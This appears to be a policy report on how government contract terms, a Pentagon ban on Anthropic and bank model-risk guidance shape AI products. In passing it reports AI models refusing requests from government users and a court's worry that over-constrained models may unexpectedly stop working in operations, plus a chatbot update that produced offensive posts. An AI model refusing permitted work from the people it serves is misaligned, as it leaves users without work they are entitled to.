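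GSA wrote a standard clause for its own contracts to bind vendors as well. It published the first draft on March 6, 2026, and planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and postponed adding the clause after industry criticized it.

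The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a license to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the AI from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's own policies. The vendor would not have had to retrain the model, so refusals learned in training could have remained. But it might have had to switch off filters that enforced its policies, removing safety protections to meet the government's terms. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft appeared soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the same issue.

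GSA dropped the sweeping license from its second draft on June 17, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also added protection for trade secrets and a chance for vendors to fix a problem before GSA terminated their contract. After receiving more than 75 further comments, GSA issued the final text at the end of September. The table shows how the main terms changed.

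| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any AI capability | LLMs that process government data | LLM products the government buys, but not a contractor's internal tools |
| Standard for answers | Unbiased AI principles | Unbiased AI principles | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
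| Responsibility beyond the main contractor | Contractor answers for every AI provider it uses | Duties pass to developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Vendor's share of the cost of removing a failed system | "Reasonable" costs, without a cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets the agency apply the terms before a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and may also add it to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA planned to include it in the November 6 update to the schedule, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

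### What developers now have to do

The data rules are strict but require little change to a model. The March draft barred vendors from using government prompts or answers to improve a model for other customers, to target advertising or to guide business decisions. Under the final clause, companies that provide hosting, support or security may see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. It also covers records that reveal how the government works, such as a pattern of questions that suggests what an agency is about to investigate. A developer can offer these terms to government alone, so private buyers may not benefit from them.

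The duty to report changes is more relevant to safety. A vendor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails, or makes answers less truthful or otherwise worse. FedRAMP's rules on changes concern the security of the service, so the duty fills a gap. For example, if an update makes a model more willing to help with a cyberattack, the agency should find out even if the agency's data are as safe as before.

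However, the developer can make the change without permission and report it afterwards. It also makes the initial judgment about whether the change is material. In the March draft, the seven days began only when the vendor identified the change, so a vendor that didn't look for side effects might have had nothing to report.

If the clause had applied to a government version of Grok in July 2025, and xAI had added the "not shy away" instruction to that version, xAI might have had to notify GSA. But the public saw the offensive posts on X almost immediately, and notice is more useful for changes that nobody outside the company can see.

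The government may also run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors". The March draft allowed it to keep its test questions and methods secret. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the tests, but also to dispute a bad result or fix its cause.

The government can suspend use at any time if it dislikes what it finds. Suspension is a stronger threat now that vendors are moving to usage-based prices, because a vendor earns nothing from a model while agencies can't use it. Suspending a $1 chatbot would have cost its developer almost no revenue.

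GSA changed the standard for the LLM's answers less than the new wording suggests. The March draft called for "commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles, so neither version guarantees a result. GSA kept the truthfulness part almost word for word. Vendors must still use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure an LLM that prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the LLM must indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. GSA removed the neutrality part, which had named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an ideological dogma and barred vendors from intentionally encoding partisan judgments.

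This term is the most likely to affect the general product, because it covers training. But private customers also want accurate answers, and "reasonable efforts" is a loose standard. If models become more accurate in 2027, it will be very hard to tell whether the clause contributed.

### Open models and the question of control

The hardest drafting problem was how to treat companies that sell the government AI products built on someone else's model. The June draft would have passed duties to developers and others who "may not be party to the prime contract" (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). This was especially awkward for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. These developers may not know that a government contractor is using their model, and they usually never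 see the data.

Nvidia and Palantir both objected to the revised clause, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Nvidia argued that publishers of open models couldn't meet the clause's requirements, so it would shut their models out of government. Palantir, which sells a platform that can run other companies' models, said it was irrational to hold it responsible for models it did not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the clause.

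GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument that duties "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final clause defines a subcontractor as someone who handles government data, so a publisher whose model runs on a contractor's own servers would normally have no duties. GSA gave Palantir less of what it asked for. The main contractor remains responsible for applying the clause and must now use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, a heavier duty than the "due diligence" in the June draft.

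Fully open models and open-source components are also exempt from the requirement to pass on the rules about foreign control. A model counts as "fully open" only if its developer publishes its architecture, parameters, code and training data. Open-weight models are not exempt, because their developers publish the parameters but not the training code and data.

A reasonable safety argument supports this distinction. Outsiders can inspect a fully open model's training data for deliberate tampering, while a hidden flaw in an open-weight model could be much harder to find. But most buyers choose open-weight models for other reasons, such as running them on their own computers and avoiding dependence on one supplier. More than 230 companies made this argument in a July letter that Nvidia attached to its comments. They also argued that closed models are not inherently safe, since they can fail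 in ways outsiders can't detect.

The cap on costs could leave an agency paying part of the bill for removing a system, even when the vendor broke the clause. Suppose an agency places a $2 million order, terminates it because of a breach, and spends $800,000 removing the system. The vendor would owe at most $500,000, and the agency would pay at least $300,000. Under the March draft, the vendor might have had to pay the full $800,000 if the costs were reasonable.

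### What critics still fear

Several changes trace to particular comments. In July, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed a three-part test for deciding which records about government use need protection, and GSA adopted a very similar one. Tillipman greeted the removal of the neutrality principles with "Hallelujah" and called the requirement unworkable (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

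The principles still have some force because the president's order binds agencies and GSA can ask vendors for related documents and test methods. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could use the phrase to reject a model because they dislike the views in its output.

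Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final clause much less harmful than the drafts, but thinks an agency could still try to coerce a vendor. The power to suspend makes this concern more serious. The June version let the government suspend a model until the vendor had fixed a performance problem, which at least implied that there was one. The final version lets it suspend use at any time, so an official could pressure a vendor without showing that it had broken the clause. Private customers can usually stop using a product for any reason too, but their political preferences matter less to the public than the government's.

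The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, sees many improvements in the clause but says parts of it could still discourage technology companies from selling to government. Commenters on the June draft had warned that they might pursue government contracts outside GSA instead. The clause would not apply to contracts diverted in this way. xAI's contract with the Pentagon's AI office, worth up to $200 million, shows that a vendor can win a large federal customer without going through GSA.

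## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a buyer rejects a supplier's safety limits

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million over two years, the same size as xAI's. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a risk to national security, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Buyers usually reject products they think need more safeguards, but the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's safety limits.

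### Limits that existed only in the contract

Claude had already passed the military's usual approval checks, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, GSA and the Pentagon authorized Claude at FedRAMP's High level.

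Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon to respect these limits because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

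During talks in fall 2025 about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

### Who should decide

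The government's best argument is that the military should be under democratic control. Voters and Congress can remove officials who misuse the military's tools, but Anthropic's executives are unelected. According to MeriTalk, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". If every supplier could add its own conditions, a commander might have to check several companies' contracts during an operation, and another company might impose conditions that Anthropic's supporters would hate.

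According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said the department had no interest in the two forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the limits protected nobody and only raised doubts about legitimate operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Having to make that call during combat would be a serious problem.

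Anthropic's best argument is that a lawful use can still be unsafe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. A developer probably knows its model's failures better than a buyer. On surveillance, Amodei argued that Congress had not written existing law with AI in mind, and two civil liberties groups made a similar case to the appeals court (ACLU and CDT, 2026). For example, an agency might lawfully obtain scattered records about millions of people but have too few analysts to combine them into a profile of each person. With AI, the agency could build those profiles without any change in the law.

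Anthropic did not claim a right to make military decisions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Anthropic's refusal to sell something would not give it a veto over the Pentagon if the Pentagon could buy the same thing elsewhere.

These arguments are more compatible than they sound, since either side can refuse to do business on the other's terms. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree mainly over doubtful cases, such as a data analysis that government lawyers approve but Anthropic regards as mass surveillance. The lawsuits were about how far the government could go beyond ending the contract, which alone would have left little to take to court.

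### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government does not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

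The next afternoon, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defense. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

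Hegseth had relied on two laws:

- **10 U.S.C. § 3252**, which dates from 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them.
- **41 U.S.C. § 4713**, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains, lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from the agency's contracts and subcontracts. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product so as to disrupt its use.

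Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. A company can challenge a designation under the 2018 law only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9. It challenged the 2018-law designation in the D.C. Circuit, and it challenged the designation under the 2010 law, Trump's directive and Hegseth's contractor ban in a federal trial court in California.

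| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | California | Temporarily blocked the directive, the contractor ban and the 2010-law designation | Civilian agencies could use Claude again |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the 2018-law designation | Claude stayed barred from Pentagon contracts |
| August 27 | California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims | Made the March result final, subject to appeal |
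| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon | Upheld the 2018-law designation |

### What the California court found

Judge Rita Lin found very little evidence behind the designation. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this evidence. To change anything, Anthropic would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test first.

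The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's criticism in the press. Lin concluded that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic's speech. Lin also held that the government should have heard from Anthropic before acting, that the designation violated the 2010 law, and that Hegseth had no authority to impose the contractor ban. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and some agencies won because they had taken no action or only interim steps.

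### What the appeals court found

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave three reasons:

- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that prevent it from doing certain tasks.
- These restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked on more than one occasion.
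- A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed.

Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favoured regulating AI, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. The 2018 law lets an agency delay that notice in urgent national security cases.

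The worry about unpredictable models is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier, and there is less evidence of a problem specific to Anthropic. The California ruling describes only one refusal, which occurred while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, questioned Claude's use in it. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

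The majority's fear is also about refusals that Claude learned in training, but the Pentagon was demanding changes to the contract. The two contractual limits could not shut anything down. If Anthropic had dropped them, Claude could still have refused a request in the middle of an operation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She and the majority disagreed over whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The definition lists sabotage, malicious functions and data theft, but also includes anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. A narrow reading would require something resembling sabotage, and openly stating limits in a contract does not much resemble sabotage. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary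 for key parts of its ruling when Congress's record describes different threats.

### Why both rulings can stand

The courts reviewed different designations under different laws. The 2010 law requires an "adversary", but the 2018 law covers "any person", so a company with no hostile intent could fall under the 2018 law alone. Appeals from California also go to the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco, not the D.C. Circuit. The Ninth Circuit had put the government's appeal against the March injunction on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

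Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for the Pentagon. Contractors may use Claude for other customers, and civilian agencies may buy Claude.

The two courts contradict each other on why the government acted, and there is evidence for both accounts. Michael's memorandum says that Anthropic's risk level rose partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which supports Lin's account. But Hegseth made his threat before Amodei publicly refused, and told Anthropic that it could avoid the designation by accepting the contract term. That supports the D.C. Circuit's account, although the dispute was already in the news when Hegseth made the threat.

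On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

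### Who stopped using Claude

Civilian agencies obeyed Trump's directive within days. GSA suspended Claude on USAi, the Office of Personnel Management blocked it, and the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access. On February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorize a Claude model. The agencies had not found anything wrong with Claude themselves.

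Much of this was temporary. After the March injunction, the administration let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, an opinion piece in National Review. By October, GSA was expanding its discount agreement with Anthropic.

Some contractors stopped using Claude even for non-military work. One Anthropic partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling doesn't require them to stop, but a contractor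 may find it cheaper to drop Claude than to prove that nobody uses it on Pentagon work. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

The Pentagon took longer to replace Claude than it had planned. On March 5, its chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. On September 10, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).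 Palantir supplies Maven, a military data platform that had used Claude, so Sankar had a reason to say the change went smoothly.

### Who replaced it, and on what terms

Most of the diverted work whose destination is known went to Anthropic's largest rivals. Maven's users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael told reporters that the users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He also said that depending on a single model from any company had been a mistake. Smaller companies benefited too, as generals and investors began calling defense AI startups, according to *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026).

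One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. This is weak evidence that the Pentagon lost a better model, because the official was complaining about features GenAI.mil lacks, such as AI agents and access to email. The example may not be shadow use either, since the official did not say whether the work at home was for the government.

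xAI accepted all lawful uses, despite the warnings about Grok from inside the government. Hegseth's January order suggests that the other suppliers accepted something similar, and he told Anthropic that none of them had raised its concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban. In an internal memorandum that leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to as "safety theater". He was hardly a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. Some employees of OpenAI and Google sided with Anthropic in court, but they did so in a personal capacity.

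None of this shows that the Pentagon has used AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic could not have detected or blocked such uses, so its limits would have helped only if officials respected them. But a contractual ban gave reluctant officials a reason to refuse. Without one, the public depends on the law and the Pentagon's own rules for protection, and the Pentagon is responsible for uses that the supplier considers unsafe.

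### How much pressure the Pentagon had

Anthropic has given no sign of changing the two limits, but under pressure from the Pentagon it had agreed to drop most of its usage restrictions before the talks collapsed. Buyers can therefore weaken a developer's safety terms as well as strengthen them. If a developer refuses weaker terms and its rivals accept them, it loses the business and the buyer still gets what it wanted.

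The Pentagon contract was small for Anthropic, worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic said in court that the full set of bans could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its total revenue must be larger than that, so the contract accounted for less than 5% of it.

Hegseth's contractor ban put far more money at risk than the contract was worth, because it threatened Anthropic's sales to every company that does business with the military. Anthropic feared losing 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. Reuters reports that Anthropic says the designation has already lost it billions of dollars in business, though the March injunction blocked the contractor ban within a month.

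Complying would have taken almost no engineering work, because Anthropic only had to delete two conditions from one customer's contract. Even a modest contract should have been worth that work, but Anthropic had other reasons to refuse. It told the court that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and it may also have feared losing employees and customers who valued the limits. A startup that earned half its revenue from the Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse.

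The government's need for Anthropic's technology also limited the pressure. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. Amodei met senior White House officials that month to discuss working together on Mythos.

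## Banks: model risk rules and generative AI

The Pentagon could set its own terms for AI, but a bank also has to satisfy supervisors, who have long expected it to test the models it relies on. For 15 years, American banks followed guidance that supervisors had written with credit scores and trading models in mind. In April 2026 the supervisors replaced it with guidance that doesn't cover generative AI.

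### What supervisors asked for in 2011

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the original guidance in April 2011. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can include expert judgment, but the output must be quantitative. This definition would cover a language model that estimates a borrower's chance of default, but probably not one that drafts emails. The supervisors still wanted "a rigorous control process" for tools outside the definition.

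Banks were supposed to:

- document a model's purpose, design, data and limitations well enough for others to examine them
- have it validated by people who did not build it, do not use it and have no stake in the result
- monitor it in use, review it at least once a year and validate any material change
- validate models bought from vendors as well as their own

If validators found significant faults in a model, the bank was to keep it out of use, or tightly limit its use, until the faults were fixed. Validation was therefore an approval step before deployment, which the bank ran itself. However, a bank that lacked the data to validate a model could still use the model if it told users about the problem and added other controls.

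### What replaced it

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC on April 17, 2026, keeps validation and monitoring but is less demanding than before. The three agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It drops the annual review, and although validation should generally still come before first use, a bank with an urgent need can start using a model earlier under extra controls. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

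The supervisors excluded generative AI and AI agents from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to choose their own controls for these technologies. The guidance still covers other machine learning. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the supervisors promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI. That request was still planned on July 9, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

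On November 4, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. Following a recent executive order, the framework uses the term "super intelligence" for the technologies usually called AI. It creates no requirements, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out, but it gives banks a good idea of what examiners may ask.

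| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance | OCC framework, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Quantitative models at all banks | Complex quantitative models, mostly at banks above $30 billion | Generative AI and AI agents at banks the OCC supervises |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned; covered if its output is quantitative | Excluded | Included |
| Check before use | Yes, in proportion to risk | Generally, with an exception for urgent needs | Banks "may" assess each use |
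| Later checks | At least once a year | Depends on the model | After material changes, and by monitoring |
| Force | Banks "should" bring their policies into line | Not enforceable | Not enforceable |

The April guidance applies when a large bank scores loan applicants with a simple statistical model but, oddly, not when it uses a language model for the same job, even though the language model is less predictable and much harder to check. The supervisors had some reason for this, because tests designed for credit scores fit chatbots badly and could have forced banks into pointless paperwork. Lending laws still apply, and the OCC's framework covers credit decisions, but the bank now has more freedom in how it checks a language model than in how it checks the simpler one.

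### A credit model goes through approval

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets wants to use conventional machine learning to predict which credit card applicants will default within a year. The details are invented, but the steps follow the guidance.

The developers write down the model's purpose, the data they used and the model's performance in their own tests. A separate team then checks whether the data resemble the bank's actual applicants, and whether small changes in an applicant's income cause implausibly large changes in the score. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, so the bank must also make sure it can extract those reasons from the model.

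The most informative check is back-testing, in which validators compare the model's predictions with what happened in a period that the developers had not used. Suppose the model predicted that 300 of 10,000 past customers would default, and 420 did. If the model were accurate and defaults were independent, the number would usually fall between about 265 and 335. The validators would look for a cause, such as a fault in the model or a recession that made many people default at once. They could reject the model, send it back to the developers, or approve it with every predicted risk raised by 40%.

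After launch, the bank keeps comparing the model's predictions with actual defaults. It also tracks how often loan officers overrule the model. If they often overrule it and their decisions turn out better, the model probably needs rebuilding.

### A staff chatbot goes through approval

The same bank also wants a commercial chatbot to help staff draft emails and look up internal policies. The April guidance does not apply, so the bank has to design its own review, perhaps using the OCC's framework as a guide.

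In that framework, the OCC ranks risk mainly by what could go wrong, not by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts text for staff. The bank would therefore probably put the chatbot in a low-risk tier. The bank would record the chatbot's purpose, which data and systems it can reach, what it may do on its own and who is accountable for it. Staff would then test the chatbot on typical questions, and the bank might approve it on condition that an employee reads each answer before acting on it.

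The approval covers only those uses, so it would not extend to a loan officer who pastes in an applicant's finances and asks whether to lend. Under the OCC's framework, a bank may reassess a use after a material change. But the software has not changed in this case, so the bank has to notice what the loan officer is doing. Some employers prevent such uses by blocking chatbots altogether.

### Where a language model resists validation

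Validators could examine the credit model's training data, but a bank that buys a language model usually can't do the same because developers keep most of that information secret. In the April guidance, the supervisors acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but say the principles of model risk management still apply. In *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), Orrick interprets this as covering even vendor models that a bank can't validate.

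A bank can still test the model's answers, compare them with another model's and restrict its use. The test results show how well the model did but not why, so they are a poor guide to how it will answer unusual questions. If the test uses published questions, the developer may have trained the model on them, and a high score is then weak evidence of how it will do on new ones.

Updates cause another problem. If the bank needed eight weeks to validate a version of the model and the developer replaced it every six, the bank would never use a version it had finished checking. It could ask the developer to keep one version fixed (version pinning), but it would then miss improvements, and the developer will eventually retire that version. The OCC suggests that banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to models that change continuously. That is realistic, but it means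 some checks will be shallower than those the credit model received.

Open-ended output makes back-testing much harder. A bank can check a default prediction against whether the borrower defaulted, but a summary of a loan file can be wrong in many ways, and the same request may produce a different summary tomorrow. The bank can have experts grade a sample of answers, but the sample can easily miss rare errors. If the experts grade 300 answers and find no serious mistakes, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 1% (at the usual 95% confidence level). With 10,000 answers a day, that would mean up to about 100 serious mistakes daily. This estimate also assumes that staff keep asking the kinds of questions that were in the sample.

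These difficulties matter less for drafting emails than for lending. An employee can usually spot a bad email, but a loan officer may have no quick way to tell that a summary left out a debt.

### Whether banks have held back

The most useful official surveys are British. The Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of financial firms said they were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. According to Tech Monitor, the survey covered 118 firms, including insurers, non-bank lenders and market operators as well as banks. Many of these firms had presumably used older machine learning for years. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up only 17% of the uses.

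*UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that adoption had reached 86% by the 2026 survey, published on October 26. Some of the increase may be noise, since even a random sample of 118 firms would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. This sample may not have been random. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) notes that all firms were encouraged to complete the survey, and those interested in AI were probably more willing to do so.

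The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a broader government survey from early 2025, in which only 21% of British firms in finance and real estate used AI, compared with 16% across the economy. That survey included estate agents and probably many small firms, which adopt AI much less often. Adoption among large banks is probably closer to 86% than to 21%.

Both surveys suggest that financial firms are being careful about particular uses of AI rather than holding back on AI as a whole. Jakubowski reports that autonomous trading remains limited, which fits the idea that firms begin where a person can still catch mistakes. But firms also use AI in important systems. The 2026 survey found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of high-materiality systems, broadly those that matter most to a firm or its customers (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality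 systems at UK financial firms*). In 2024, outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses, but that figure also covers minor systems, so the two figures do not show a trend.

This is only indirect evidence about SR 11-7, because British supervisors apply their own model risk principles. Adoption rates also don't measure delay, and banks rarely publish the request and approval dates needed to calculate it. American supervisors may be collecting some of this information. They have begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), but what examiners learn about individual banks is generally confidential.

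The April 2026 change offers a possible natural experiment. If model risk rules were slowing the adoption of conventional credit models, banks just below the $30 billion threshold should have adopted such models faster after April than banks just above it. The difference may be small, because the guidance is no longer enforceable for either group and the OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not need to validate models every year. Comparing the two groups can't show whether the rules slowed chatbot adoption, because the supervisors excluded generative AI for banks of every size.

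### Whether developers changed their products

Banks have good reasons to ask AI developers for documentation, fixed model versions and audit rights. It is much harder to show that model risk rules caused developers to provide any of these. Developers commonly offer fixed versions through their APIs, but software companies also want them, because an unexpected update can break a product. Published test results are also useful to all customers, not only banks.

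Developers will probably agree more readily to requests that cost them less. Adding an audit right to one bank's contract costs little. Offering a fixed model version costs more because the developer has to keep old models running, but it can sell that version to many customers. Access to training data would help validators most, but developers are most likely to refuse it because it could reveal trade secrets or invite lawsuits.

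The April guidance probably weakened banks' bargaining position with AI developers. Previously, a bank could tell a developer that supervisors expected banks to validate purchased models as thoroughly as their own. The new guidance excludes generative AI, and for the models it still covers, supervisors accept that vendors may withhold information. A bank can still refuse to buy a product, but it then has to explain to its own staff why a competitor accepted it.

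The bank remains responsible for how it uses the model, whatever the developer discloses, and its insurance may not cover the losses. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report that lawsuits related to generative AI in the US grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps. The percentage is so high partly because there were probably few such lawsuits in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Customers also bear some of the risk. If a faulty model wrongly rejects a loan applicant, the applicant loses the loan and may never learn that the model was wrong.

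### Whether AI lending moves to non-banks

Strict rules for banks could push AI lending toward companies that bank supervisors don't examine. SR 11-7 covered banks and their holding companies, so an online lender that was neither could deploy a new credit model without following it. Consumer protection laws would still apply, but nobody would routinely check whether the lender had validated its model. If a borrower switched from a cautious bank to such a lender, the rule would have moved the risk instead of reducing it.

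There is no proof that this has happened on any scale. Non-bank lenders were growing long before generative AI, partly because banks had to hold more capital after the 2008 financial crisis, so their growth is not evidence that model rules caused it. The headline figures from the British surveys combine banks with non-bank lenders, so they can't show a shift from one to the other. A convincing study would compare similar loans before and after a change in the model rules. If the old rules had been diverting AI-based lending to non-banks, banks should regain some of it after April 2026, especially in products where AI predicts default much better than older methods do.

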